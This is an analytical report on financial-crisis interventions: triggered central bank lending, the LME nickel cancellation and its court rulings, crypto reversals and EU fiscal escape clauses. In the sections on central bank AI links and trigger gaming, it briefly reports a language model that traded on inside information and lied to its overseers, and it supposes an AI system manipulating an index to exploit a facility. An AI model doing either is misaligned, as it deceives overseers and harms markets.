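Better information leaves the threshold where it was but makes traders act together. When signals are poor, some traders leave a weak bank early and others stay too long, so officials see small withdrawals before large ones. When signals are precise, almost all traders leave at about the same time, and officials lose that early warning. If traders rely heavily on the same public information, a bank may survive or collapse depending only on what each trader expects the others to do. Danielsson and Uthemann argue that AI systems push markets toward this kind of coordination because they learn from similar data and often come from the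 same few suppliers.

The model does not measure time in hours or days. It uses the probability p to stand in for speed, so the paper's claim that crises could shrink from days or weeks to minutes or hours is a judgment rather than a result of the equations. The claim is plausible, given how quickly depositors pulled their money from Silicon Valley Bank without AI agents. But it depends on firms handing such decisions to software, which few UK firms allow so far. The AI traders in the model are also perfect maximisers, unlike the cautious language model in the BIS cash-management experiment, which did not face a run.

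### Facilities that start by themselves

A slow central bank makes runs more likely if traders consider how it will respond. Danielsson and Uthemann (2025) make this central to their policy argument in *How central banks can meet the financial stability challenges*. They think committee decisions will come too late, and propose triggered facilities, which are programmes agreed in advance that lend cash or securities as soon as set conditions hold. Banks would have automatic access, and other firms with a large presence in important markets might too. Collateral rules and haircuts (margins between an asset's value and the loan against it) would protect the central bank.

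Their paper argues for the facility but leaves it out of the equations, where it is easy to add. Suppose all traders are AI, and a facility halves the loss from staying in a crisis, from 4 to 2. Staying gains 6 with probability θ and loses 2 otherwise, so it breaks even at θ = 0.25, down from 0.40. The example bank, with θ = 0.325, no longer suffers a run, so the facility never has to lend.

A second, more far-reaching proposal is for the central bank to run its own AI system, connected directly to those of private firms. It could query the firms' systems about how they would react to a fall in prices or a change in policy, and look for the level of stress at which many would sell together. In a crisis it would test several interventions on them and carry out the best one, with or without human supervision. Systemic Risk Centre (2025), a restatement by the same two economists, cites as a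 precedent the Bank of England's 2024 exercise, in which human participants took months to work through how firms would adjust their strategies as an imagined crisis unfolded.

The scientific committee of the European Systemic Risk Board, which oversees the EU's financial system, also includes changes to central bank lending among its proposals on AI, alongside stronger circuit breakers (ESRB, 2025). There is therefore wider agreement that lending facilities need to change than that they should be automatic.

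The links are the weaker half of the plan. A firm has reason to make its system look calm when the regulator asks, and Danielsson and Uthemann themselves cite an experiment in which a language model traded on inside information and then lied about it to its overseers. Asking can also reveal the central bank's concerns. If it suddenly asks 30 banks' systems what they would do if gilts fell 15%, all 30 banks learn what it is worried about.

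Letting an official AI choose the intervention conflicts with the same two economists' argument that AI is least reliable in a crisis, because each crisis differs from the past it learned from. Danielsson's lecture slides, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), add that authorities will probably use the same few models as the firms and share their blind spots. If both sides miss the same danger, their agreement will look like evidence that there isn't one. A lending programme with a published rule avoids this problem. In an earlier paper with Robert Macrae, the two economists called for a kill switch for any AI that regulates the financial system.

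### Moral hazard before the crisis

A facility that works reduces a bank's need for cash, and its benefit can disappear if the bank responds by holding less. Suppose the example bank moves 10 of its 20 in cash into more loans of the same kind. Its assets are still worth 110, but it now becomes insolvent once withdrawals pass 22.5 instead of 32.5. That is below the 0.25 threshold, so the run the facility had prevented comes back.

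Bagehot's high rate does little to stop this. If loans earn two percentage points more than cash, moving 10 from cash into loans earns a bank an extra 0.2 a year. If the bank then has to borrow 10 for a month once every 20 years, at two points above the market rate, the extra interest averages about 0.0008 a year, or about 1/240 of the gain. A high rate discourages needless borrowing in a panic, but banks pay it too late and too rarely for it to change what they hold in normal times.

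An annual fee would work better. From 2015 Australia's central bank charged banks 0.15% a year for a promise of emergency cash against agreed collateral, and it later raised the fee. Regulators can also set requirements directly. After 2022 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee called for pension funds of this type to be able to withstand a 2.5 percentage point rise in gilt rates before needing help. Any triggered facility needs a similar fee or requirement, because collateral rules protect the central bank from loss but don't make the borrower hold more cash.

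Danielsson and Uthemann (2024) are more optimistic in *How the Financial Authorities Can Respond to AI Threats to Financial Stability*. They argue that a public rule can keep moral hazard low because a rule that prevents runs seldom has to pay out. The argument is right about the cost to the central bank, but it doesn't account for a bank that has quietly halved its cash and now relies on the rule every day.

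### Gaming the trigger

Suppose a facility opens when an index of bond prices falls 10%, and then lends 85 against any bond with a face value of 100. A fund whose bonds are worth 70 could borrow 85 against each and default, gaining 15 per bond. When the index is down 9.5%, the fund has good reason to sell bonds in the index to push it down the last half point. An AI system that searches for profitable strategies could find this one without anyone suggesting it.

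Banks have already exploited emergency lending terms set by formula. After Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, the Fed used Section 13(3) to lend to banks for up to a year against government bonds at full face value, even though the bonds' market price had fallen. It tied the interest rate to what markets expected rates to be over the following year. When traders began to expect cuts, the formula set the loan rate at about 4.9%, while the Fed was paying banks 5.4% on money they kept with it. A bank could borrow $1 billion, leave it at the Fed and earn about $5 million a year with no risk. The Fed had designed the programme over a weekend, and it changed the formula in January 2024, weeks after the gap opened. Software might have found the gap within minutes.

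Lending less than the bonds are worth would fix the problem in the bond example. If the facility lends 60 against a bond worth 70, the fund gains nothing by defaulting, no matter what set off the trigger. Using an average price over several minutes would also make the index more expensive to move.

A lending facility that is always open needs no emergency trigger. Since 2021 the Fed has offered overnight loans against government bonds to large dealers and banks on every working day, at a rate it sets. No one can trigger the lending by pushing the market past a threshold, and a borrower who doesn't need the money just pays interest on it. This approach is consistent with Bagehot's rules. But an always-open facility covers only the firms and assets the central bank is prepared to deal with every day, and it helps only firms that have prepared to use it. Silicon Valley Bank did not test its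 access to the Fed's ordinary lending in 2022, and on its last day it was still trying to move collateral into place.

### Lending by mistake

An unnecessary loan does much less damage than an unnecessary trading halt, provided the collateral is good. If a facility lends £10 billion against gilts for a week and it turns out nothing was wrong, the borrowers pay interest and return the money. Purchases are riskier. If the Bank of England had bought £19.3 billion of gilts on a false alarm and their price had then fallen 10%, it would have lost about £1.9 billion. Short, secured loans can therefore have a lower trigger than purchases.

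Software is badly placed to avoid the expensive mistake of lending to an insolvent firm. In the earlier example, a facility could pay out 66.7 to the insolvent bank within minutes. By the time a supervisor looked at the bank's loans, the quickest depositors, presumably AIs, would have withdrawn their money.

Limiting the automatic part would contain this. The facility could automatically lend up to, say, a fifth of a bank's deposits against collateral already checked and in place, and leave any further lending to officials. In the example, that is 20, which together with the bank's cash is enough to pay out 40 without selling a loan. This would give officials hours to act, as the first step of a graduated halt does in a market.

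Danielsson notes that the central bank may be unable to deliver emergency money if a cyberattack has stopped the payment system, and that a payment that fails for technical reasons can look like evidence that a bank is insolvent. An automatic facility that treats missing payments as a sign of a run would lend to the wrong firms through a broken system. Another set of slides, *The global financial system in 2026* (Danielsson, 2026), compares rescuing every troubled bank to putting out every forest fire, which lets undergrowth build up and fuel a worse one. Each rescue also uses up money and credibility, so a facility triggered by ordinary bad weeks would leave the central bank less able to respond to a rare severe crisis.

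### Whether to keep the terms uncertain

Central banks have often been vague about whether they would rescue a bank, on the theory that a bank unsure of rescue will be more careful. AI gives them another reason to be vague. Daníelsson, Macrae and Uthemann (2019), in *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*, point out that predictable rules are easier to optimise against and that the usual defence is to randomise. They add that this is difficult in finance, where rules have to be open, fair and reasonably stable.

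Vagueness about emergency lending can make a bank fail in a run. If AI traders in the example put the chance of help at only a half, the expected loss from staying in during a crisis is 3 and the run threshold is 0.33, so the bank, at 0.325, fails. In 2008 the Fed helped Bear Stearns in March, let Lehman Brothers fail on 15 September and rescued AIG the next day. Investors who had tried to guess its policy from one case were wrong about the next. There is little evidence that the uncertainty had made firms more careful beforehand.

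Discretion is better used to set the size of later lending, and worst used to set collateral, price and who may borrow. A firm can't prepare its collateral for terms it doesn't know, and Starr sued over terms invented overnight. The Bank of England's facility for pension funds and insurers partly follows this division. Its terms are public and the firms have signed up, while the Bank decides when to open it. If AI systems make runs as fast as Danielsson and Uthemann expect, that decision would take too long, but the Bank could make a small first loan automatic and still control the rest.

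Under US law, it would be difficult to create a lending programme for firms other than banks that opened automatically, and doing so would probably require new legislation. Section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act requires five board members to vote for such lending and the Treasury Secretary to agree, based on a finding that circumstances are already unusual and exigent.

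## Cancelling transactions after the fact

Cancelling a completed trade takes money from one party and gives it to the other, unlike an emergency loan, which puts money into a market and is later repaid. The losing party's loss can be calculated exactly, whereas a trading pause stops everyone for the same few minutes and nobody can say exactly what they would have earned in that time. If a trader sold 1,000 tonnes of nickel at $80,000 a tonne and the price then fell to $50,000, cancelling the sale costs the seller $30 million and saves the buyer the same amount.

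A reversal is less urgent than a pause. A falling market may need to stop within seconds, but a completed trade can usually wait an hour or two while someone checks the facts and hears from the people who would lose. It can't wait much longer, because traders soon hedge the trade, resell what they bought or borrow against it.

### Clearly erroneous trades

US exchanges can cancel a trade as "clearly erroneous" when its price is far from the market price, for example because someone typed an extra zero. They had no fixed cutoff for a fall that hit hundreds of stocks, as the flash crash of May 2010 did, so they decided afterwards to cancel trades priced more than 60% away from the pre-crash price.

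For a share worth $40 at 2:40, sales below $16 were cancelled. Someone who had sold at $15.90 got the shares back, while someone who had sold at $16.10 lost $23.90 a share. Cancellation could also hurt buyers who had helped to steady the market. Suppose a trader bought 1,000 of these shares at $15 and resold them at $30 a minute later. The exchange cancels the purchase but not the sale, so the trader must buy 1,000 shares at $40 to deliver them, and a $15,000 profit becomes a $10,000 loss. Traders who expect this will hesitate to buy in the next crash.

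The SEC later criticised the process as not transparent. In September 2010 it approved fixed cutoffs of 10% for events affecting five to 20 stocks and 30% for larger events. Two years later, a faulty Knight Capital program traded 154 stocks, so the 30% cutoff applied, and the New York Stock Exchange cancelled trades in only six. Knight had to bear the rest of its loss, but everyone who had traded with it could work out which trades would stand.

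### The nickel squeeze of March 2022

The London Metal Exchange (LME) sets prices that metal producers and manufacturers use around the world. Its main nickel contract is an agreement to deliver the metal in three months. In early 2022 several firms held large short positions, which lose money when the price rises. One was Tsingshan, a Chinese industrial company that had built its position mainly through private deals the exchange couldn't see. Russia's invasion of Ukraine raised fears about nickel supplies, and the price climbed. Firms with short positions then bought nickel to limit their losses, which pushed the price higher.

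LME Clear, the exchange's clearing house, stands between every buyer and seller. To protect itself, it collects margin, which is money or collateral that covers losses as prices move. A firm that sold 1,000 tonnes of nickel at $30,000 a tonne owes about $18 million in margin when the price reaches $48,000, and another $32 million if it reaches $80,000. If the firm can't pay, LME Clear takes over its position and has to buy the nickel itself.

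On Monday 7 March the price rose from just under $30,000 to an official close of $48,078. LME Clear called for more than $7 billion in margin that day. Three members missed the morning deadline, and one had still not paid by evening. At 4 p.m. an LME committee considered capping the price but decided the idea needed more work. The exchange's chief executive, Matthew Chamberlain, thought the market was still orderly because fear of sanctions on Russia could explain the rise.

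### The night the price bands went off

The LME's trading platform had automatic price bands. One kind limited the gap between consecutive trades, and another, the static band, limited how far the price could move over a longer period. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2025) reports that no metal had hit its static band before 7 March, and that the exchange had never told the market static bands existed. When nickel hit the limit early that morning, staff widened it in steps from $2,350 to $6,000.

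The overnight shift was usually two people in Hong Kong. They were trained to treat the bands as protection against typing errors and faulty programs, so their priority was to let genuine trades through. When Shanghai's exchange suspended nickel trading on 7 March, they asked London whether the LME should do the same, and a colleague replied that the LME didn't use circuit breakers. Nobody told them that senior managers were considering suspending the market.

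The price kept rising after the platform reopened at 1 a.m. on 8 March, and traders called to complain that the bands were rejecting their orders. At 4:49 a.m., with nickel at $60,000, the Hong Kong staff turned the bands off. They emailed managers in London, but nobody there was reading email at that hour. The static band had limited the rise to $6,000 an hour. Without it, the price rose by $41,365 in 79 minutes, to a peak of $101,365, and two trades eight seconds apart differed by $5,300.

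Chamberlain woke at about 5:30 and soon concluded that the market had become disorderly. The LME suspended nickel trading at 8:15. Its senior managers learned only around the following day that the bands had been off.

Leaving the bands on would have slowed the crisis but probably not prevented it. At $6,000 an hour, nickel could have reached about $68,000 by 6:08. If margin calls rose in proportion to the price, members would still have owed about $12 billion, far more than on Monday. But the slower rise would have left more time for someone to wake up and respond.

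### Four options on the morning of 8 March

At 7:24 a.m. LME Clear's head of market risk sent round a calculation showing that, at a price of about $80,000, members would have to find another $19.75 billion by 9:00. LME Clear expected at least five to default. It would then have to buy nickel to close their positions, which would push up the price, raise everyone else's margin calls and cause more defaults. Adrian Farnham, who ran LME Clear, called this a "death spiral".

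At 9:00 Chamberlain, Farnham and at least 23 other executives met online for 52 minutes to decide what to do with the trades already made that day. The Court of Appeal's *R (Elliott Associates) v London Metal Exchange* (2024) sets out their options.

| Option | Extra margin due | Executives' view |
|---|---|---|
| Let the trades stand and charge margin at their prices | $19.75 billion | Several members would probably default |
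| Let the trades stand and charge margin at Monday's close | $570 million | LME Clear could hold too little collateral |
| Let the trades stand at adjusted prices | Not given | Unfair, because the parties might not have traded at those prices |
| Cancel the trades | Members paid a call based on Monday's close | Chosen |

At 12:05 p.m. the LME cancelled every nickel trade made since midnight. Mining Weekly's *Hedge fund Elliott loses appeal against dismissal of LME nickel lawsuit* gives the usual estimate of their value, $12 billion, but the FCA puts it at $13.4 billion.

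Midnight was a convenient but inaccurate cutoff. Nobody at the meeting could say when trading had become disorderly, so Chamberlain chose Monday's close, the last time he was confident it had been orderly. Sales at about $50,000 soon after 1 a.m. on Tuesday were therefore cancelled, while Monday's trades stood, even those at about $55,000.

The nickel market reopened on 16 March, after Tsingshan's banks agreed to support the company. The LME introduced daily price limits, and the nickel price fell.

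### Elliott's case and the courts' answers

The US hedge fund Elliott had bought options in 2021 that let it buy nickel at $23,000 to $27,000, so it was selling at a large profit that morning. Elliott said the cancellation cost it $456 million, and the trading firm Jane Street said it lost about $15 million. UK law protects an exchange from damages over its regulatory decisions unless the exchange acted in bad faith or breached human rights. Elliott did not allege bad faith, so its claim for damages depended on the human right to property.

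The High Court rejected both firms' claims in November 2023, and the Court of Appeal unanimously dismissed Elliott's appeal in October 2024. The judges addressed five main disputes.

#### Whether the LME had the power

The LME's rules said "the Exchange may cancel, vary or correct any Agreed Trade or Contract" where it considered this appropriate. Both sides accepted that the law limits this power to exceptional cases. Elliott argued for a much tighter limit, relying on the EU regulation that also requires trading venues to have kill functions. That regulation mentions cancelling trades after a technical malfunction and requires a published policy.

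The Court of Appeal held that the regulation covers algorithmic trading on the electronic platform, whereas Elliott had traded through brokers. The judges added that defining an exceptional case in advance might even be undesirable. Leaving the term undefined lets an exchange act in a crisis nobody foresaw, but traders who know the power exists can still be unsure which trades are at risk.

#### Whether Elliott should have been heard

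Several members had called or written to the LME that morning, worried about their margin. One told the LME at 6:30 a.m. that it now had to cancel trades. Nobody consulted the traders who stood to lose from a cancellation.

The High Court's *Elliott Associates and Jane Street Global Trading v The London Metal Exchange* (2023) gave the exchange wide discretion over whom to consult, and treated the firms' choice to trade under its rules as highly significant. The Court of Appeal held instead that judges must decide for themselves what a fair procedure requires, and that agreeing to a contract doesn't weaken the ordinary protections of public law.

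Elliott still lost. An open meeting could have delayed the decision until the next day while weak firms kept trading other metals, and traders might not have revealed their positions in front of competitors. The notice of suspension had also warned that the LME might reverse the morning's trades, which gave Elliott nearly four hours to object. In court, Elliott suggested only that the LME should have let the trades stand and charged margin at Monday's close.

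#### Whether there was a milder option

That alternative would have required only $570 million in extra margin, or $750 million by the High Court's figure. The judges accepted Farnham's reason for rejecting it, which was that if a member defaulted, LME Clear's losses might depend on prices of up to $100,000, while its collateral would cover prices only up to $48,000.

The argument is weaker economically than legally. Members that had sold nickel before 8 March still had their short positions after the cancellation, and LME Clear's risk on those positions depended on the price at which the market reopened, because cancelling the trades did not change the value of nickel. The cancellation mainly removed the recent prices that would have required LME Clear to demand margin at once, which gave Tsingshan's banks time to act.

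#### Whether Chamberlain knew enough

Chamberlain had not investigated why the price was rising and did not know about the bands. Elliott's expert witness, a former LME head of market operations, argued that a market is orderly if traders can reach it, orders match, prices are published and nobody is cheating. On that view, a short squeeze is an ordinary event.

The High Court preferred the guidance of IOSCO, the international body of securities regulators, which treats large unbalanced positions as a possible source of disorder. The Court of Appeal added that knowing about the squeeze would only have confirmed Chamberlain's view, and that knowing about the bands could not sensibly have changed it.

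#### Whether the LME took property

The High Court held that Elliott's trades were not property because they had not finished clearing. The Court of Appeal was willing to treat them as property, but this did not help Elliott because its rights had always been subject to the exchange's power to cancel. A lawful cancellation therefore took away nothing that Elliott had owned unconditionally.

Elliott warned that the first ruling raised fundamental questions for traders on other UK exchanges too, according to The Independent's *US hedge fund loses £360m legal challenge against London Metal Exchange*. That concern is reasonable because similar powers exist wherever the same legislation applies. But the Court of Appeal called the price spike "a once in a generation event", so its ruling gives little support to cancelling trades after ordinary price swings.

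### The penalty and the conflict of interest

In March 2025 the FCA fined the LME £9.2 million for weak controls, not for the cancellation. It was the FCA's first enforcement action against a UK exchange of this kind. Staff had no training in recognising a disorderly market, alerts went to mailboxes that nobody read at night, and the exchange had not published how its bands worked. Its managers knew by about 9 March 2022 that the bands had been switched off, but the LME did not tell the regulator until 19 May, although the FCA had asked about the bands on 6 April. The FCA did not consider the delay deliberate.

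The LME acknowledged the findings and accepted that the price had risen faster than it would have if some of the exchange's systems had worked differently, according to its response reprinted in Markets Media's *First FCA enforcement and fine against a recognised investment exchange*. The fine was about a fortieth of the profit Elliott said it had lost, and none of the fine went to traders.

Critics also objected that the LME had an interest in the decision. It and LME Clear share an owner, Hong Kong Exchanges and Clearing, and some directors. Clearing houses normally have to put some of their own capital towards a default once the failed member's money runs out. Godell (2023), in *Everyone loses as London's High Court rules for LME in nickel case*, wrote that the exchange had annulled the trades to prevent its own collapse. Elliott argued in court that the LME had used its power to protect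 its members at the expense of people who had traded lawfully.

The LME replied that it had acted for the market as a whole, and the judges agreed. The LME has a good argument, since Elliott could collect its profits only if LME Clear was able to pay them, and a chain of defaults would have endangered LME Clear's ability to pay. Chamberlain also can't have been covering up the mistake with the bands, because he didn't know about it. But the courts decided only whether the exchange had acted lawfully and rationally, not whether someone with nothing at stake would have made the same choice.

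### MakerDAO's auctions and its emergency shutdown

On a blockchain, code carries out trades and no exchange can simply cancel them. MakerDAO is a lending protocol that issues DAI, a token meant to be worth one dollar, against crypto-assets that borrowers lock up. In 2020 a borrower needed at least $150 of collateral, usually the cryptocurrency ether, for every 100 DAI. If the collateral fell below that level, the program auctioned it, kept enough to cover the debt plus a 13% penalty, and returned the rest. A borrower who owed 100 DAI and had $149 of collateral would expect to get back about $36.

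On 12 March 2020 ether lost more than 40% of its value in a day. Heavy use of the network drove up fees and kept many automated bidders' offers from getting through. More than a third of the auctions ended with a winning bid of zero, so bidders got about $8.3 million of ether for free. The borrowers got nothing back, and the protocol was left with debts that no collateral covered.

Holders of MKR, the protocol's voting token, could change its rules but couldn't recover the ether, which the auction winners had already withdrawn. They lengthened the auctions and covered the shortfall by selling about $5 million of new MKR, which diluted their own holdings. In September 2020 they voted against compensating the borrowers. MKR holders would have borne most of the cost of compensation, so in this case the conflict of interest favoured refusing a remedy.

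MakerDAO had an emergency power that it had described to users from the start. Anyone could shut the system down by putting 50,000 MKR, about 5% of the supply, into a special contract, but would lose those tokens. The program would then fix the price of the collateral, let borrowers withdraw whatever exceeded their debts and let DAI holders exchange their tokens for a share of the rest. If it fixed ether at $200, one DAI would be worth 0.005 ether. If ether then dropped to $150, that ether would be worth 75 cents.

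Shutdown therefore settles everyone's claims from that moment without undoing earlier transactions. It would not have helped the borrowers who lost their ether on 12 March, and MKR holders did not use it then. They used a shutdown that May to retire an older version of DAI, after giving users months to switch. Making the holder pay to use the power discourages false alarms, but it would not stop someone who expected to earn more by betting against the system.

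### The JELLY market on Hyperliquid

Hyperliquid is an exchange that runs on its own blockchain and offers futures on crypto-assets. On 26 March 2025 a trader took a short position of about $4 million in futures on JELLY, a small and thinly traded token, and opposite positions in other accounts. The trader then bought JELLY elsewhere and drove its price up several-fold. The short position ran out of margin, and Hyperliquid's software passed it to a vault holding other users' deposits. The vault's paper loss soon exceeded $10 million.

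The validators, who run the computers that confirm the blockchain's transactions, voted within minutes to end trading in the contract. They settled it at $0.0095, roughly the price at which the short position had begun and a fraction of the market price at the time. The vault made a profit of about $700,000. Someone who had bought a million JELLY at $0.02 and seen the price reach $0.04 would have gone from a $20,000 gain to a $10,500 loss.

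Users had been told that their contracts followed an outside price feed, not a price the validators could choose. The LME's executives had rejected adjusted prices as unfair for much the same reason. The validators could correctly argue that a manipulated price was meaningless, but they replaced it with the price that most favored the vault. The foundation behind Hyperliquid also controlled most of the votes at the time. It promised to compensate every user except those it had flagged as suspicious, which repaired most of the harm to honest traders.

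### The frozen funds on Sui

On 22 May 2025 an attacker exploited an arithmetic error in Cetus, the largest exchange on the Sui blockchain, and took about $220 million. The attacker moved about $60 million of it to another blockchain. Sui's validators then refused to process transactions from the attacker's addresses, which froze the other $160 million or so. A transaction on Sui needs approval from validators holding more than two-thirds of the votes, so validators holding just over a third can block one by refusing to sign.

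Returning the money was a bigger step than freezing it, because Sui had been presented to its users as a system in which only the holder of an account's private key can move its assets. The validators voted on a software change that would let the network transfer the frozen funds without the attacker's signature, to an account controlled jointly by Cetus, the Sui Foundation and a security firm. About 90% of the votes were in favor. The foundation didn't vote with its own tokens, but it lent Cetus money to help repay users.

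Separating the freeze from the transfer was the best part of the process. Validators could justify the freeze on early evidence because they could lift it if it proved to be a mistake. They held a public vote before the transfer, which would be hard to undo. This was also the easiest of the cases to defend, because validators took the money from the person who had stolen it. But the network now has a proven method for taking assets from an account, and the next dispute may be over a trade that one side merely considers unfair.

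### When a reversal is defensible

| Reversal | Who decided | What users had been told | Interest in the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| US shares, 2010 | Exchanges and FINRA | Clearly erroneous trades could be cancelled, with no cutoff for a crash this wide | Exchanges' reputation and customers |
| Nickel, 2022 | LME's chief executive | The exchange could cancel trades when it thought this appropriate | Same owner as the clearing house at risk |
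| JELLY, 2025 | Hyperliquid's validators | Contracts followed an outside price feed | Protected the exchange's own vault |
| Sui, 2025 | Sui's validators | Only the key holder could move assets | Owned tokens whose value depended on trust in Sui |

Rules that warn traders about cancellations are most useful when they state the price beyond which trades will be cancelled. Suppose the LME had promised to cancel only nickel trades more than 25% above the previous close. Traders would have known when they traded that every sale up to about $60,100 would stand. But margin calls at that price would have required members to pay roughly $7.4 billion, slightly more than on Monday, so a cutoff has to take account of what members can pay. Daily price limits, which the LME now has, work better than a cancellation cutoff because they block extreme trades before anyone relies on them.

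The people deciding should also put a figure on both the harm they expect to prevent and the losses they will impose. The LME had an estimate of the margin calls and likely defaults before it acted, but neither judgment mentions an estimate of what the cancellation would cost sellers. Hyperliquid had a much weaker case for intervening, because its vault reportedly held about $230 million and a loss of $10 million or so would have been painful but bearable.

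Compensating traders for lost profits makes a mistaken cancellation less harmful and discourages careless ones. An exchange that had to pay a tenth of those profits would have owed Elliott about $46 million, enough to make it seriously consider milder options. Paying during a crisis could weaken the exchange, so it could collect the money later from the members that the cancellation saved.

The decision to cancel trades should belong to someone who neither gains nor loses from it. The LME emailed the FCA at 6:28 a.m. to say that it would need to suspend trading, but it decided by itself to cancel the trades. An outside official could have used the hours before noon to read short, confidential submissions from both sides, which would have met the Court of Appeal's concern about traders revealing their positions in public. The traders whose orders had suddenly stopped being rejected at 4:49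 a.m. could have told the official that the price bands were off.

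## Suspending automatic rules in public finance

Critics of the London Metal Exchange objected that it stood to gain from cancelling the nickel trades. The same conflict of interest is routine in public finance, because a government that suspends its own borrowing limit gets to spend the money it borrows.

### Borrowing limits, automatic payments and payment software

Governments automate three different parts of public finance. Borrowing limits cap the deficit or the growth of spending. Spending on unemployment benefit and similar payments rises when the economy shrinks, without anyone voting for the increase. Payment software works out what each person is owed, or sends the money.

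A borrowing limit can conflict with payments that rise in a recession. Suppose a country pays €12,000 a year to each of a million unemployed people, and a recession adds half a million more. The cost rises from €12 billion to €18 billion while tax revenue falls. Under a fixed limit, the government would have to cut at least €6 billion elsewhere when the economy is already short of spending.

The formula in a fiscal rule can allow for ordinary recessions. Germany's borrowing limit, for example, lets the government borrow more in a downturn and requires it to borrow less in a boom. An escape clause, which lets a government suspend a binding rule in defined emergencies, is meant for shocks too large for the formula to handle.

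Governments usually override automatic payments by increasing them, but their software can limit how they do it. In March 2020, many US states' ageing benefit systems couldn't calculate a separate top-up for each unemployed worker, so Congress added a flat $600 a week, which gave most recipients more than they had earned at work.

### The EU's general escape clause

EU countries are supposed to keep their deficits below 3% of national output and their debts below 60%. In 2011 they added a general escape clause to the Stability and Growth Pact, the rules that enforce these limits. The clause applied in a severe economic downturn across the euro area or the whole EU, provided that extra borrowing did not endanger governments' finances in the medium term.

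The European Commission, the EU's executive, used the clause for the first time during the pandemic. Its president announced the plan on 17 March 2020, and the European Commission's *activation of the general escape clause of the Stability and Growth Pact* (2020) followed three days later. There were no statistics on the slump yet, so the Commission relied on its own expectations. A week earlier it had published a scenario in which output fell by 1%, but it now thought the fall could match that of 2009. Finance ministers agreed on 23 March that the conditions for using the clause were met, according to the Council of the EU's *Video conference of economics and finance ministers, 23 March 2020* (2020).

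Acting on a forecast was right, since waiting for the figures would have taken months, but setting no end date was a mistake. In March 2021 the Commission said its main test for keeping the clause would be whether activity had returned to its level at the end of 2019 (EU Reporter, *Relaxation of fiscal rules extended to start of 2023*). The EU economy regained that level later that year, but in 2022 the Commission extended the clause to the end of 2023, citing the war in Ukraine and high energy prices.

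The European Fiscal Board, an independent panel that advises the Commission, objected to the extension. Its chair, Niels Thygesen, said that the Commission had extended the clause "without a sufficient economic case being made" (European Fiscal Board, 2022). The board noted that some governments had increased spending in 2021, much of it permanently, although the EU economy grew by more than 5%. The economy also grew in 2022 despite the shock of the war, so it was not in the severe downturn the clause described. The clause had taken six days to activate and stayed in force for nearly four years.

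The European Commission also gave governments looser guidance than the clause required. It had stressed in 2020 that the Pact's procedures would continue, but in 2021 it gave every country the same advice, without figures. Numerical recommendations for each country resumed only when the clause ended, according to the Commission's guidance for 2024.

A 2024 EU reform replaced the old rules with a yearly limit on each country's net spending. The limit excludes interest and the part of unemployment benefit that varies with the economy. The regulation, adopted by the European Parliament and the Council of the EU (2024), has two escape clauses.

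| | General clause | National clause |
|---|---|---|
| Who starts it | The Commission | The country, by asking the Commission |
| Test | A severe downturn in the euro area or the EU | Exceptional circumstances outside the country's control, with a major effect on its finances |
| First period | One year | Whatever limit the Council sets |
| Extensions | Up to a year each, after an opinion from the Fiscal Board | Up to a year each |

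Under either clause, the Commission must first find that the extra spending won't endanger the country's finances in the medium term, and the Council, made up of national ministers, then makes the final decision. The one-year limit and the Fiscal Board's opinion address most of the complaints about 2020 to 2023. But they apply in full only to the general clause, and the EU has since used the national one.

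### National clauses for defence and energy

In March 2025 the European Commission invited all EU countries to request the national escape clause so that they could spend more on defence. The Commission's *Accommodating increased defence expenditure within the Stability and Growth Pact* (2025) explained that the general escape clause was unavailable because there was no severe downturn. It argued that Russia's war on Ukraine was an exceptional circumstance outside governments' control.

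The war was outside governments' control, but its cost was less clearly so. A pandemic empties shops and fills hospitals whatever a government decides, whereas a defence budget rises because ministers choose to raise it. The Commission counted planned increases in defence spending as part of the war's effect on public finances, so a government could help meet the test by announcing that it would spend more.

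The national clause runs for four years, from 2025 to 2028. The Commission chose that period because weapons projects are slow, and the regulation sets no maximum length for a national clause. A general clause would have needed a new decision every year.

The clause covers the rise in a country's defence spending since 2021, up to 1.5% of national output a year. If spending has risen from 1.5% of output to 3.5%, the clause covers 1.5 points of the increase, and the other 0.5 counts against the normal limit. The regulation contains no such cap, and *Dilemmas for the EU in deficit-financing of defence expenditure* (2025), a working paper from the Brussels research institute Bruegel, called the cap legally questionable. Without one, though, the Commission would have found it much harder to show that governments' finances were safe.

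The Council of the EU (2025) activated the escape clause for 15 countries on 8 July 2025, and 18 had it by October 2026, according to Heimberger's *Europe's Defence Surge Will Squeeze Social Spending Once the Escape Clause Expires* (2026). Italy then became the 19th to ask. By then the clause also covered some spending to reduce dependence on imported fossil fuels, up to 0.3% of output a year and 0.6% in total from 2026 to 2028, according to Xinhua's *European Commission backs Italy's bid for defense, energy spending flexibility* (2026). Ministers approved Italy's request on 9 November. Its finance minister, Giancarlo Giorgetti, said the clause would strengthen defence and energy security while protecting the public finances, according to Di Capua's *Ok Ue all'Italia sulla clausola di flessibilità per difesa ed energia* (2026).

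In June the European Fiscal Board (2026) opposed the extension to energy. It accepted that conflict in the Middle East had caused a serious rise in energy prices, but expected governments to use the new freedom far more widely than necessary, as they had in 2022 and 2023. It argued that exempting a type of spending whenever political pressure for it builds encourages the idea that budgets involve no trade-offs. Heimberger takes nearly the opposite view, arguing that investment in energy security does more lasting good for growth than defence spending, much of which goes on imports and staff.

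Heimberger and the board are partly answering different questions. Heimberger may well be right that the investment is worthwhile, but long-term investment doesn't need an emergency power. The board's advice to make household support temporary and pay for it with savings elsewhere suits a price shock better.

#### What still counts and how the limit returns

A national clause doesn't excuse other overspending. In November 2026 the Commission judged the 2027 budget plans of six euro countries at risk of material non-compliance, according to EUbusiness' *States urged to act on EU policy priorities and control public finances* (2026). The clause had applied to three of them, Croatia, Lithuania and Slovenia, for more than a year. The Commission also said it might end Italy's deficit procedure in 2027, partly because the clause covers some of the country's spending.

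The return to normal limits will be harder than after the pandemic, because soldiers' pay and new equipment will still cost money in 2029. A country with an output of €1 trillion that uses the full allowance spends an extra €15 billion a year. If its government spends €500 billion in total, 40% of it on social protection (roughly the EU average, according to Heimberger), taking the whole €15 billion from social protection would cut those programmes by 7.5%. The Commission expects governments to shift money gradually from other parts of their budgets. In March the European Fiscal Board (2026) urged them to plan for this before the clause ends.

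Part of the exemption will also continue after 2028. If a government signs a contract for tanks during the four years and the manufacturer delivers them later, the clause still covers the cost. This avoids penalising a country for a manufacturer's delays, but it gives governments an incentive to sign as many contracts as possible in December 2028.

### Germany's debt brake and the unused €60 billion

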